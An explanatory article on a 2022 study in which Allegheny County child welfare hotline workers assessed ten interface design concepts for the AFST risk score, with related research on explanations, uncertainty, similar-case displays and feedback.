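# Interface design concepts for child welfare decision support: the 2022 study by Anna Kawakami, Haiyi Zhu and colleagues

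## How do workers use the risk score, and how was the study done?

Child protection agencies in the United States run telephone hotlines for reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Agencies do not investigate every report, so hotline staff screen them. Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have used a statistical risk score to help them do this. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) runs the software that produces the score, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). The AFST was the first automated predictive model used by any child protection agency, and agencies in California and Colorado have since introduced similar ones.

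Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues asked what a better interface to that score might look like in *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*. They showed ten design concepts (sketches or descriptions of interfaces that do not exist) to 12 hotline workers who used the AFST in their daily work, and recorded what the workers would do with each one and why. The paper appeared at the Designing Interactive Systems conference in June 2022.

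Anna Kawakami and Venkatesh Sivaraman are joint first authors. The other six are Logan Stapleton, Hao-Fei Cheng, Adam Perer, Zhiwei Steven Wu, Haiyi Zhu and Kenneth Holstein. All but Stapleton, then at the University of Minnesota, were at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Zhu, a specialist in human-computer interaction, advised or co-advised the doctoral work of Kawakami, Stapleton and Cheng. Zhu's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists other work on algorithms in public services, including a 2021 study of what people affected by child welfare models consider fair, a 2023 study of AI in homeless services and a 2024 guidebook for agencies considering AI proposals.

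### From the phone call to the decision

Someone, say a teacher or a relative, phones in a report, which the county calls a referral. State staff put it in one of two legal classes. If it alleges abuse as state law defines it, the county must investigate. The rest are "general protective service" referrals, mostly about neglect, and there the county has a choice. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) put their share at about 82 percent of referrals in the period after the AFST came in. The software scores both classes, but the score enters the decision only where the county has a choice, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2024) explain in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. (The second and third of these authors built the tool under contract to the county. That matters more for their findings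 about its effects than for their account of the procedure.)

The call screener takes the report, checks the details with the person who made it, and looks up everyone named in it in the county's data warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the courts, the jail and other services. The screener also adds other relevant household members to the file. The screener runs the AFST after these steps, so they usually have an opinion before they see the score. The score ranges from 1 to 20 and appears on a bar shaded from green to red, without an explanation. The model scores each child in the home separately, but the screener sees only the highest score.

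Next the screener recommends either screening the referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screening it out, which records it without further action. The supervisor receives the case report, the score and the recommendation, and makes the decision. The supervisor may disagree with the score or the recommendation, and can ask the screener to make more calls if there is too little information. In an April 2024 research summary, Allegheny County DHS counted more than 80 decisions a day at this stage. Caseworkers who take over a screened-in family never see the score.

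A score of 18 or more makes screen-in "mandatory" when the referral includes a child of about 16 or younger. The screener then sees the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number. A supervisor can still screen the referral out, but must override the default and justify the override in writing.

Since late 2018 the county has also had a low-risk protocol, which recommends screening out the referral. Workers can override it without special approval. At first it applied to referrals with scores under 11 in which every child was at least 12 years old. In October 2019 the county widened it to scores of 12 or less and children aged 7 or older. Under the original rules, 24 percent of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol and 4 percent under the low-risk one. For the other 72 percent, the worker saw a numeric score and had full discretion.

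### What the score predicts

Developers trained the model to predict only the chance that a court will order a child's placement in foster or other out-of-home care within two years if the county investigates. The score ranks children by that predicted chance but does not show the chance itself. Each step on the scale holds five percent of the child-level records, so a score of 20 puts a child in the top five percent. Scores of 18 to 20 therefore cover 15 percent of children's records, but 24 percent of referrals fell under the high-risk protocol. Part of the gap presumably arises because each referral gets the score of its highest-scoring child.

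Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe how they built version 2. They began with 82,211 records of children referred between 2010 and 2014 and kept the 45,801 in which the county had investigated, because they could observe what followed an investigation only in those cases. Each record had 451 candidate predictors, drawn from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records. They fitted the model with LASSO, a form of regression that discards predictors that add little, which left 126. Given one child who was later placed and one who was not, the model ranks the placed child higher about 76 percent of the time (74 percent among Black children, 77 percent among others), compared with 50 percent by chance.

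Version 1, in use until November 2018, had two models. One predicted placement, the other predicted re-referral (a new report on a child whose first referral the county had screened out), and the screener saw the higher score. The developers dropped the re-referral model for several reasons. Custody disputes could produce high scores because the same people call repeatedly about the same issue. Referral is also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicts future referrals tends to over-represent Black children. Hotline staff found the model's high-scoring cases less and less convincing, and when the developers compared scores with hospital injury records, the re-referral model added nothing to the placement model.

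The model still used past referrals as *predictors*, though, so a family can score higher because neighbours or ex-partners report it repeatedly. Workers often brought this up.

Version 2 also added the type of allegation as an input and left out public benefits records, whose format had changed. Version 3 followed in July 2019. The researchers did their study when the tool had been running for nearly five years, so their participants were almost certainly using version 3.

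The county still uses the AFST. On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, which was online at the end of October 2026, Allegheny County DHS describes the tool in the present tense as a support for staff judgment, not a replacement. The county also describes the score there as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but the developers did not train the model to predict that. They did test whether the score was linked to harm. The odds of a hospital or emergency visit for an injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after any other, and 1.46 times as high for injuries classed as abusive. The link was weaker for Black children (1.41 and 1.23). As a placebo, they ran the same test on cancer, which should be unrelated to abuse. They found no significant link overall, but among non-Black children the odds ratio was 1.68 and the confidence interval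 excluded 1. The score is therefore a loose proxy for harm, and a worker who reads it as the likelihood of harm is misreading it.

### What the researchers saw at the hotline

The design interviews were one part of a larger visit. In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) report the rest of the visit, about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews with nine call screeners and four supervisors. The researchers sat beside workers and asked them to think aloud. They watched 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the AFST, and 14 decisions by supervisors. Because they saw so few decisions, most of the findings rest on what workers told them.

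Workers knew very little about the tool. Several remembered training years earlier on how to run it and view the score, but few recalled anyone telling them which data it used or how much each item counted. One call screener asked the interviewer how it worked. The county had deliberately withheld these details from staff, fearing they would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted, even though it published the same details on its website.

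So the workers improvised ways to understand the score. Call screeners would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" (C7) before running the tool. (The researchers label call screeners C1 to C9 and supervisors S1 to S4.) Others ran the tool without one family member, ran it again with that person included, and compared the scores. Their guesses were often good but sometimes plainly wrong. C7 told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new allegations to an existing case and watched the score go up. S2 had once seen a score fall from 14 to 7 and could find no change in the inputs.

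Workers knew that an analytics team met monthly to review how often they overrode the high-risk protocol. Nobody could name an acceptable override rate, but several felt they had exceeded it in some months, and some admitted to going along with a high score against their own judgment. Others said the score never changed their decisions, but this was not always true. C1 had said so, then switched a recommendation from screen out to screen in while a researcher watched, after seeing a high score that was below the mandatory range.

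The override form has a text box that can also be used to give feedback on the model. One supervisor said that usually nobody acknowledged what they wrote. Workers who did get replies described them as explanations of why the score had been right, and some stopped writing feedback.

In its 2024 summary, DHS accepted that staff had little idea how the AFST calculates its scores, though it noted that it had provided training. It also took the study as evidence that the county was using the tool prudently, because screeners build their own account of each family before deciding whether to rely on the score. That interpretation fits much of what the researchers observed, but it fits poorly with the accounts of workers who said they had screened families in because they thought someone was counting how often they disagreed with the score.

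### How the design study worked

The researchers made two visits over two weeks. They brought three design concepts to the first, two about uncertainty in the score and one about similar past cases. Between visits, they reviewed their notes together for design opportunities, and they brought seven more concepts to the second. At least one came almost directly from a worker, C3, who had wished aloud for a way to take things out of the score and "play with it". In the paper, the researchers sort the ten concepts into four groups.

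| Group | Design concept | What it would give the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancies between human and AI decision-making | Factors the AI did versus did not consider | The inputs that drove the score, beside relevant things the AFST cannot take into account |
| | Factors the worker may not have considered | A prompt, when worker and score disagree, listing inputs the worker may have passed over |
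| | Type of "risk" predicted by worker vs AI | A question to reflect on: are you and the model predicting the same thing? |
| Enabling worker-AI dialogue | Q&A with the AI | A more human-like AFST that could answer any question |
| | Worker control in AI predictions | Controls for adding or removing factors and people, with a recalculated score |
| Communicating uncertainty | Uncertainty interval | A probability curve drawn over the score |
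| | Uncertainty due to unusualness | A warning that the case is unlike the training data, with reasons |
| Measurement and feedback on historical decisions | Similar past case outcomes | The three most similar past cases and how they turned out |
| | Feedback on quality of worker-AI decisions | A confidential record of the worker's own past decisions and their outcomes |
| | Measuring quality of worker-AI decisions | A yardstick that compares decisions with later placements and re-referrals |

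Seven of the ten had sketches. The type-of-risk, Q&A and feedback concepts were verbal prompts only.

For the first three concepts, the researchers adapted real historical cases with identifying details removed. They re-encoded the AFST's inputs in a form people could read, then found each case's nearest neighbours, the past cases whose recorded data differed least from it. They used these neighbours as the similar cases, and measured how unusual a case was by counting the neighbours within a set distance. For the later concepts, they wrote hypothetical cases, guided by earlier analysis of the county's data. Workers' objections to the first three concepts therefore applied to something close to what a working system would have displayed, whereas the later concepts were easier to imagine at their best.

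For each concept, the interviewers asked how the worker might use it, whether it would influence decisions, how useful it seemed and what should change. They skipped the usefulness question for three concepts meant to generate ideas: Q&A, type of risk, and measuring quality. The researchers analyzed 9.5 hours of transcribed audio and six pages of notes. They worked with the county as outside researchers, but did the analysis and writing independently. None of them had professional experience in child welfare.

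Thirteen people took part in the fieldwork, and 12 of them, all but supervisor S4, did the design interviews. Seven workers attended the first visit and ten attended the second. Four attended both, and the researchers showed those four only the new concepts the second time. Twelve of the 13 participants agreed to audio recording.

Because the study took place during working hours, some workers ran out of time, and no concept got responses from all 12. Nine workers gave their views on similar past cases, eight on worker control, six on feedback about their own decisions, and four on Q&A. When the paper reports that "all" participants liked an idea, it means eight or fewer workers.

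## What did workers want to know about the score and change in it?

Workers saw a score from 1 to 20 and had to guess what it was based on. Five of the ten design concepts addressed this problem. Three compared the information the worker and the model each used, and two let the worker question or change the score.

### Which factors went into the score

The interviewers introduced the first concept by asking workers whether they would want a notice explaining why the AFST had scored a case differently from them. They then showed a sketch with two lists, one of the inputs that had most influenced the score and one of things a worker might consider but the AFST could not use. Kawakami and colleagues report that six of the eight workers who saw the sketch found it helpful.

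S2 would have used the lists to decide when to override. If the top factors had little to do with the family, S2 would have better grounds for disagreeing with the score. C7 wanted to see only unusual factors, because screeners have already read the file by the time they run the tool. S1 wanted the factors' weights as well as their names, and asked how much the score depended on income, comparing a family on public assistance with a person making over $100,000.

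The developers had removed public benefits records from the model in 2018, so S1 was worried about an input that the model no longer used. Many workers also thought that adding people to a report raises the score. In their field study, Kawakami and colleagues checked this against the published weights and found that adding parents or alleged perpetrators raises the score, but adding children lowers it. Even a plain list of factors would have corrected some of these misunderstandings.

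The design paper ends with 13 numbered takeaways. The first, which comes from these two lists, is that an interface should show the factors a human would be expected to use, in contrast to those the AI uses.

### Why a list was not enough

The second concept was a prompt that would appear only when the worker's recommendation and the score were far apart. It listed inputs the worker might have overlooked. Six of the seven workers who saw it found it at least somewhat helpful, and they seemed willing to change their minds if the tool gave them good evidence. But all seven said its value would depend on how much detail it gave.

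One example factor on the sketch was that this was the mother's fourth referral. C2 asked, "What is in the report?" All four referrals might concern the same incident, or they might come from neighbours who are tired of her and report truancy or children playing outside. Two people might also be reporting each other in turn, which C2 said happens a lot. Each round of these reports tends to raise the score.

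In such a case, the sketch could correctly show what had raised the score, and C2 would still not know whether the children were in danger. To find out, C2 would need to read the earlier reports and see who made them and why.

A fourth referral can also mean something much worse. In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) say that one motive for building such models is the deaths of children whom the agency never investigated despite several reports. A screener who has seen a lot of feuds might dismiss repeated reports too quickly. So the prompt is useful if it gets C2 to go back to the old reports, but does little good if C2 just accepts the count or dismisses it.

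Workers thought the prompt could also help them justify their decisions to supervisors. Takeaway 2 is that explanations should support tasks like this as well as the decision itself. S2 had reason to want such help because caseworkers sometimes complained to S2 about families screened in under the high-risk protocol, and S2 could not easily explain the decision to people who never see the score.

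### Do explanations improve decisions?

Sibyl is a working display that Zytek and colleagues built with screeners in a Colorado county. One of those colleagues, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped build the AFST. The county's model is similar to Allegheny's, with the same kind of regression, the same prediction target and the same 20-point scale. Sibyl's main screen lists the model's inputs, with bars showing how much each one raised or lowered the score.

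Thirteen screeners tried the tool on real referral narratives, with names changed, paired with synthetic records. They marked the factor list as helpful in 91.8 percent of 73 case analyses. They never marked a general ranking of the model's inputs, not tied to a particular case, as helpful. This is good evidence that screeners like using factor lists, not just the idea of them.

Zytek and colleagues did not measure whether screeners made better decisions. Some of the reasons screeners gave for trusting the model are a little worrying. The most common, in ten answers, was that the score agreed with what they already thought. Five answers cited the number of factors on the screen, as in "Very few risk factors", although one heavy factor can outweigh several light ones. The display could also accurately reflect the model and still confuse people. It showed two parents' missing dates of birth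 as a factor that lowered the risk, and one participant could not imagine why that would protect a child.

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, point to a more serious problem. In several earlier experiments, explanations led people to rely too much on a model, even when it made large errors that they might otherwise have noticed. A list of plausible reasons can look just as convincing when the score is wrong.

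The other half of the first concept, the list of information the model doesn't have, might counteract this. Holstein and colleagues tested a similar idea on 664 people who were guessing house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house, but the model had only five of them. One group got no notice of this, one got a notice at the start, and one got a reminder with every house.

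The constant reminders changed how people worked. Participants with a lot of experience browsing for homes had tended to rely on their own judgment, but with the reminders they combined the model's estimate with facts the model lacked. Participants' guesses were closer to the true price than the model's by about $17,500 per house without any notice and about $20,200 with constant reminders, but this improvement was not statistically significant. The single notice at the start made less experienced people less accurate.

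Estimating house prices is easier than screening child welfare reports. Participants had only eight facts to consider and learned the true price after each of 12 practice houses, so most worked out which missing facts mattered without help. A screener has far more records to review and gets little feedback. Reminders might do more good at a hotline, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Two kinds of risk

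For the third concept, the interviewers asked whether the AFST might be predicting a different kind of risk from the one workers considered. All five workers who were asked agreed that it was. C7 and S3 thought about safety over days to months, whereas the model predicts placement within two years. C7 said that screeners ask whether a child will be harmed soon, not really whether the child will be removed from home.

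The outcomes differ as well as the time spans. C9, who believed the tool predicted involvement with public services, pointed out that a parent who keeps up with mental health treatment is doing something good. The published weights only partly support this worry, since a record of substance abuse slightly raises the score but a record of neurotic disorders slightly lowers it. S1 said a 15-year-old who skips school may get a high score because of the family's history with other programmes, but did not think truancy put a child of that age at high risk.

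Kawakami and colleagues explain that the designers chose a longer-term prediction target to nudge workers towards considering longer-term risk, as some tools in health care do. Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, add that the designers wanted it to complement the attention workers already paid to immediate outcomes. A good argument for this choice is that the screener has just spent a phone call on the current allegation and is more likely to miss a long family history. A score that repeated the screener's judgment of the allegation would add little.

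The field study found reasons beyond distrust for workers' resistance to the score. Some workers rejected the whole idea of screening on long-term risk because they did not think it was their job. Others were open to it but did not know how to combine long-term risk with their judgment of the immediate allegation. County managers tended to attribute the resistance to distrust. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director of DHS complained that screeners focus on "the immediate allegation" and described getting them to trust the score as "a process".

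The second group had a problem that more trust would not have solved. Suppose a screener concludes that a child is safe this week and the score comes back as 17. The screener's judgment and the score can both be right, and the screener still has to decide whether to investigate. This also weakens the second concept, because a prompt listing what the worker "may not have considered" implies that the disagreement may be an oversight, when the worker's judgment and the score may be about different things.

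Takeaway 3 is to involve workers in designing prediction targets meant to complement their decisions. One objection is that workers might pick a target that only confirms what they already do. Kawakami and colleagues partly answer this by writing that if a target is supposed to *change* how workers decide, designers should work with them to identify where current decisions could improve and how the tool would help. This seems the most important of the first three takeaways, because a better display of a score is still of limited use if the score predicts the wrong outcome.

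### Asking the tool questions

For the fourth concept, the interviewers asked four workers to imagine a "more human-like" AFST that could answer any question. The workers wanted to ask which factors mattered most and what made a case unusual enough for the score to be unreliable. C7, who used the score at work, would "love to know" which data sources the tool used. C7 also wanted to see how the tool had scored similar families and what had happened to them.

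C6 asked for a timeline of a family's earlier scores. This led to takeaway 4, that workers should be able to see how the predicted risk has changed when a tool assesses the same people repeatedly. In C2's example, a timeline might show the score rising with each report while the allegations stayed the same.

Language models make this kind of conversation easy to build, and they can process case narratives, which the AFST cannot. In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) had 24 social service practitioners in Southeast Asia try an assistant on their own anonymised case files. Practitioners liked it for writing reports and suggesting things to look into. But in one case of family conflict the assistant left out the risk of violence, and senior staff worried that juniors would not notice bad output. The assistant ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now long out of date.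 *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reported on work with a large Canadian child welfare agency, where language models helped trace themes through a case but could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A language model could therefore help C2 find out what was in the earlier reports, but C2 would still have to read them.

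### Taking the father's record out

All eight workers who saw the fifth concept, control over the inputs, expected it to help them in their daily work. The researchers had intended it partly as a way to learn how the score behaves, but workers wanted to use it to correct the score. They said the current procedure made them include people who had no part in the child's life, such as distant relatives and relatives who had died, and they believed these people affected the score too much.

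S1 described a father who went to jail ten years ago and is now "a productive citizen". The county's data includes the jail record but nothing that shows how he has changed. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who made the same complaint about a ten-year-old prison term. During the field visits, the researchers watched a call screener set aside a parent's criminal history because the parent had a clean record for the past decade and other signs suggested that the parent's life had changed.

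Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full record for S1's family gives a score of 18, which makes screen-in mandatory. With the new control, the screener could remove the jail term, rerun the tool and get 14. C3 and C7 suggested that the case report show the supervisor both scores. S2 wanted a text box requiring the worker to explain the change, partly because writing out a reason makes people check whether it is a good one. The supervisor would then decide, knowing what the screener removed and why. If the score had stayed at 18, the screener would have learned that the jail term was not the reason for the high score.

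The same control could raise a score. In one case from the field study, the AFST gave a low score because it had no information about a relative who was visiting the child. The caller's allegations about that relative were alarming, and workers screened the case in. With the new control, they could have added the relative to the calculation.

Colorado's screeners were much less enthusiastic about something similar. Sibyl had a "sandbox" in which they could change up to four inputs and watch the score move, and they marked it as helpful in only 16.4 percent of case analyses. Zytek and colleagues suggest that screeners had too little time and that the sandbox helps only someone with a specific question in mind. Another reason may be that the records were synthetic, so screeners had no private knowledge of a real family with which to correct them. It may also have mattered that the sandbox was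 for experimenting, whereas Allegheny's workers imagined sending the adjusted score to their supervisor. The Colorado result is still the stronger evidence, because 13 screeners had a working tool and mostly ignored it, while the eight Allegheny workers were approving of a sketch.

There is also less evidence that an adjusted score is accurate. The developers fitted and tested the model on records that nobody had edited in this way, so their accuracy figures do not cover a score calculated after a worker removes information that seems irrelevant. Inputs also overlap. A Sibyl user could change a child's age without changing the separate age-group inputs, so the record described a child who could not exist. In Takeaway 5, Kawakami and colleagues call for research into whether adjustable risk scores are technically feasible, and they expect that building and validating one would take a lot of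 work.

### Would workers game it?

In the example above, the edit lowered the family's score from 18 to 14, which took the family out of the high-risk protocol. A worker could make the same edit just to avoid the override procedure. The county told staff so little about the model because it feared this would happen. That fear is reasonable. Kawakami and colleagues cite a study by Saxena and colleagues in which caseworkers altered the inputs to another decision tool, CANS, because they saw no other way to regain control over their decisions.

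But Allegheny's workers thought this way despite the secrecy. One field study participant believed that the type of allegation affected the score and did not want "to go super crazy on allegations" if that would raise it unfairly. A supervisor cannot see that kind of adjustment, but the workers' proposal would show the supervisor the original score, the new score and the reason for the difference.

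In *Using a Machine Learning Tool to Support High-Stakes Decisions in Child Protection* (2021), the tool's designers, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, say "transparency by design" contributed to the AFST's success. That is a fair description of what the county publishes, but much less so of what its hotline staff knew.

Takeaway 6 is to design bureaucratic structures that let workers adapt a prediction to the case while remaining accountable for it. Kawakami and colleagues leave open how much control is too much. If workers remove every factor they disagree with, the score will match their own judgment and no longer help them find what they missed. C3 and C7 both worried at first that they might make biased choices about what to leave out, and C7 wondered whether screeners were "educated enough" to do it, but both changed their minds after seeing the sketch.

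### Training workers to disagree well

*Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* sets out the next step by Kawakami and colleagues, a plan to design training materials with hotline workers. The plan started from what workers should be able to do after training, such as recognise cases in which the model is less reliable. One sketch let workers practise decisions on historical cases and get immediate feedback. Another, based on a guessing game already played informally at the hotline, had them guess the score and see how close they came. The team did not plan to fully develop or deploy these materials for the AFST, and expected the work to show that the hotline needed a fundamentally different kind of tool.

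This led to an online experiment in which Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (*Training Towards Critical Use*, 2023) randomly assigned participants to different conditions in a simulation of child maltreatment screening. After practising with the AI's predictions, novices began to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their written explanations showed that they used the case narratives, which the model did not have, to judge when to rely on it.

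This result is encouraging, and it fits what C2 said about the fourth referral: the useful skill is knowing what the score leaves out. But the team judged the novices by how closely they resembled experienced workers, because child welfare has no clean record of the right answer for each decision. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the novices disagreed with the model in the right cases.

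## Why did similar cases, uncertainty and feedback divide the workers?

With the other five design concepts, workers would have compared a family, the score or their own decisions with what happened in past cases. They disagreed about these concepts much more than about the factor lists or the adjustable score.

### Finding three similar families

The similar-case sketch by Kawakami and colleagues showed the three cases in the county's data that were most similar to a given case, with their outcomes. The simplest way to measure similarity is to count the features on which two cases differ.

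In an invented example of what this can miss, a screener has just received a referral about Family A, and the county investigated Family B four years ago.

| | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier referrals | 4 | 4 |
| Type of allegation | Neglect | Neglect |
| Age of youngest child | 6 | 6 |
| Parent with a jail record | Yes | Yes |
| What the reports describe (not coded) | Two neighbours in a feud, each reporting the other's children for playing outside alone | A mother who is drinking more each month and a child who is losing weight |

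The records for Family A and Family B match on every coded feature, so the distance between them is zero and Family B appears at the top of the display. If Family B's child went into foster care, the screener learns very little about Family A from that outcome.

Three cases are also very few. Suppose two of the three neighbours ended in placement, which looks like a risk of 67 percent. The Wilson interval is a standard way to work out which underlying rates are compatible with a small sample. If *p* is the share of cases that ended in placement, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

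(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For two placements out of three, this gives a range from about 21 to 94 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the formula assumes the three families are random draws from a group with the same risk. With 200 placements among 300 neighbours, the range would shrink to about 61 to 72 percent, but the 300th nearest family would be much less like Family A than the third nearest.

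### Consistency or entrenched bias?

The question in the paper's title came from supervisor S3, and it gives a misleading impression of what workers thought. Of the nine workers asked about similar cases, six found the idea at least somewhat useful, two did not and one was unsure.

C1 and C6 thought it could make decisions more consistent across workers. C1 also wanted "trends and statistics and factual information" to support a recommendation when the stakes were high.

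The county's experience with the score gives some reason to doubt the first hope. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared 11 screeners who had each handled at least 350 referrals both before and after the county introduced the AFST. They expected the screeners' results to become more alike because everyone would see the same score for the same referral. They found no significant change, although this comparison had the least statistical power of those they made.

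C3, C7, S1 and S3 worried that the display would perpetuate existing biases. C7 feared that workers would start to assume that similar cases always end the same way. The display could perpetuate bias if, for example, past screeners were quick to screen in families with a jail record. More of those families would then have had an investigation that could lead to placement. The display would show those placements as outcomes, which would give the next screener a reason to screen in another such family.

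Screeners in Colorado raised the same worry when Zytek and colleagues showed them a mock-up with timelines of similar cases. They said their profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to past ones, because this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. The team left the timelines out of Sibyl's decision tool. County officials suggested using the timelines afterwards instead, to investigate predictions that looked odd.

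This seems the better use, and C7 had wanted to use the Q&A concept in the same way, to check the tool's record on similar families. A case that scored low but later ended in placement is useful evidence about the tool, even if it is weak evidence about the family in the current call.

Other workers doubted that the display picked the right cases. C2 said that many variables missing from the sketch determine whether a child goes into placement, and C6 said the display's value would depend on how much detail it gave about the earlier case. Takeaway 10 is to let workers help define what counts as similar. C2 might add who made the reports and why, which would distinguish Family A from Family B. But the county would first have to code that information for every past case.

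*Comparables XAI* (2026) offers another approach, borrowed from property valuers, who adjust the price of a similar house for the ways it differs from the one they are valuing. It cites user studies in which examples helped people work with a model better than lists of attributes did, which gives some support to the six workers who liked the idea. It also warns that examples become harder to compare when cases have many attributes, and a child welfare record has hundreds. Adjustments can help with recorded differences, but there are no recorded differences between Families A and B.

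### Can anyone compare families?

S3 said of the similar cases, "It's not this case." That is true of every past case, including the tens of thousands of records the score is based on, so the objection seems to rule out all statistical prediction.

In 1996, the psychologists Grove and Meehl answered a version of the objection that statistics don't apply because each case is unique. They imagined a patient who asks how often an operation works and how many people die from it. The doctor replies that percentages make no difference because the patient is unique. Nobody should accept that answer. Similarly, a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver with one bullet in six chambers and a revolver with five, would be mad not to care about the odds.

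S3 also compared referrals when asked about another concept, saying that one with no perpetrator listed might stand out as unusual.

Choosing which past cases to use is a harder problem, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that it troubles all the main interpretations of probability, because the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. Roth and Tolbert illustrate it in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (2025) with an older puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten boy scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian and a boy scout, so the chance that he failed to pay is 99 percent, 10 percent or 33 percent, depending on whether he is grouped with all attendees, boy scouts or Canadians, and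 a group of people exactly like him would contain only Alfred.

Roth and Tolbert say that machine learning does not avoid this problem, because a model also groups people who differ. But they show that the problem gets easier with many predictions. If two models disagree about thousands of families, researchers can take the families to which the first model gives a clearly higher risk and count how many ended in placement. The true rate cannot match both models' averages, so at least one model is wrong about this group, and its developers can correct it. Each correction reduces the model's error, and after enough corrections the two models agree about almost everyone.

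If a county screens thousands of referrals and can observe the outcomes, it can therefore have good reason to prefer one model to another, but it still cannot find the one correct probability for Family A.

S3's objection is weak against using statistics to rank thousands of referrals, but much stronger against showing a supervisor three similar cases. The AFST does not calculate its score from similar cases, so a worker could see a score of 5 next to three families whose cases all ended in placement. S3 may also have been making a moral objection, that the county should not investigate a family because of what other families did, and better accuracy would not answer that objection.

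Grove and Meehl accept that a single fact can sometimes justify disregarding a formula's prediction. In their example, an equation gives a professor an 84 percent chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but the professor is in a hip cast. The cast justifies ignoring the equation because it is obvious and its effect is certain. A dead relative who still counts towards the score is nearly as clear a reason to discount it. A feud between callers is a much weaker reason, because the worker has to infer the feud and a neighbour who calls out of spite may still be right about the child.

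They then argue that most overrides of this kind must be mistaken, because clinicians who overrode formulas correctly would have outperformed the formulas overall, and studies show that they did not. This assumes that the clinician and the formula predict the same outcome. Hotline workers and the AFST mostly predicted different outcomes, so the argument does not directly apply to them.

### A curve that many would ignore

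Kawakami and colleagues designed the two uncertainty concepts to help workers decide how much weight to give the score. In the first, they drew a probability curve over the coloured bar to suggest that the same case could receive a range of scores.

Most workers found the sketch of an uncertainty curve unhelpful, which agrees with earlier research in which people given a curve and a single number often used only the number. S1 and S3 would have read only the curve's peak, C5 expected to be "even more confused", and C2 and C4 distrusted the score for reasons a curve would not address. But C3 and C6 thought the curve could help in borderline cases where they were unsure themselves, and C7 and C9 said they might return to the referral documents if the range was wide.

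The curve is also hard to interpret. C1 took the lower end to mean that past reports were unfounded and the upper end to mean that investigators had confirmed them. Workers could reasonably want that information, but a generic probability curve does not show it. A narrow curve also would not mean that the outcome was certain. Even if workers knew that a child's risk of placement was exactly 30 percent, they could not say whether that child would be placed.

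Takeaway 7 is to explain uncertainty through concrete causes that workers already recognise, such as missing or unreliable information, instead of a generic curve.

### Would the software notice that a case is unusual?

Workers preferred the second concept, a notice that few cases in the county's data resembled the current one, with a list of the features that made it unusual. C6 thought this would help when nobody could explain a high score.

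C2 and C7 were most interested in one item on the sketch, "no perpetrator listed". It reminded C7 of a child with serious behavioural health problems who had received services in another county. Allegheny's data did not include those services, and the child got a low score. The hotline eventually had to screen the case in anyway.

This is a good argument for warning workers about missing data, but counting neighbours might not have caught the problem. In Allegheny's data, a child whose treatment records are in another county looks like a child who never had treatment. Many children never had treatment, so this child could have plenty of near neighbours, and then the notice would not appear. "No perpetrator listed" is easier to catch because the file contains a visible blank. To catch C7's case, the software would need a record that the child had used services elsewhere, or at least that the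 family had lived there.

The county already had a basic rule about missing history. According to Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, the AFST at first produced a score only if the county's records already included a child on the referral. This excluded many babies whose parents had long histories, so from December 2016 a record for anyone on the referral was enough. As a result, a family could get a score that looked ordinary even if the county had records on only one member.

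The model may still give a reasonable estimate for a case with a rare combination of features, and it can misjudge a case when an ordinary-looking record obscures the decisive fact.

S3 thought the notice was unnecessary because supervisors can see for themselves that a referral names no perpetrator. That seems right for blanks in the referral, but much less so for records that nobody at the hotline knows are missing. Takeaway 8 is to develop methods for explaining a model's uncertainty in terms of features of the data. Takeaway 9 is to help workers understand their own uncertainty and adjust their decisions to it. For C7's child, that could mean a prompt to call the other county before trusting a low score.

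### Who else would see the feedback?

Hotline workers rarely learned how their decisions had turned out. The interviewers asked six of them to imagine confidential feedback on their past cases, and four expected it to be at least somewhat helpful. Some hoped to learn from mistakes and notice their own biases. S2 said workers currently got mostly negative feedback, and thought a better system could also tell them what they had done well.

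S1 and C2 did not want the feedback. S1 felt that the hotline had no control over a case once it left the call centre, and that workers had enough to worry about. Both feared that managers would take over the feedback and use it to judge them, even though the interviewers had described it as confidential. This fear was reasonable, since managers already reviewed overrides every month.

C2 kept a private list of cases and sometimes looked up what had happened, but said this did not affect later decisions. Relying on the list might have misled C2, because it contained the cases that had made C2 curious. C2 would learn more from a complete record. Grove and Meehl warn that people remember their correct predictions and forget their wrong ones, and recommend keeping a running count of both.

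Even a complete record would contain more about families who were screened in than about those who were screened out. When a case is screened in, an investigator looks at the family and writes down what they find. The worker usually hears nothing about a screened-out case unless somebody calls again, and that silence could mean that the child is safe or that nobody has noticed any harm.

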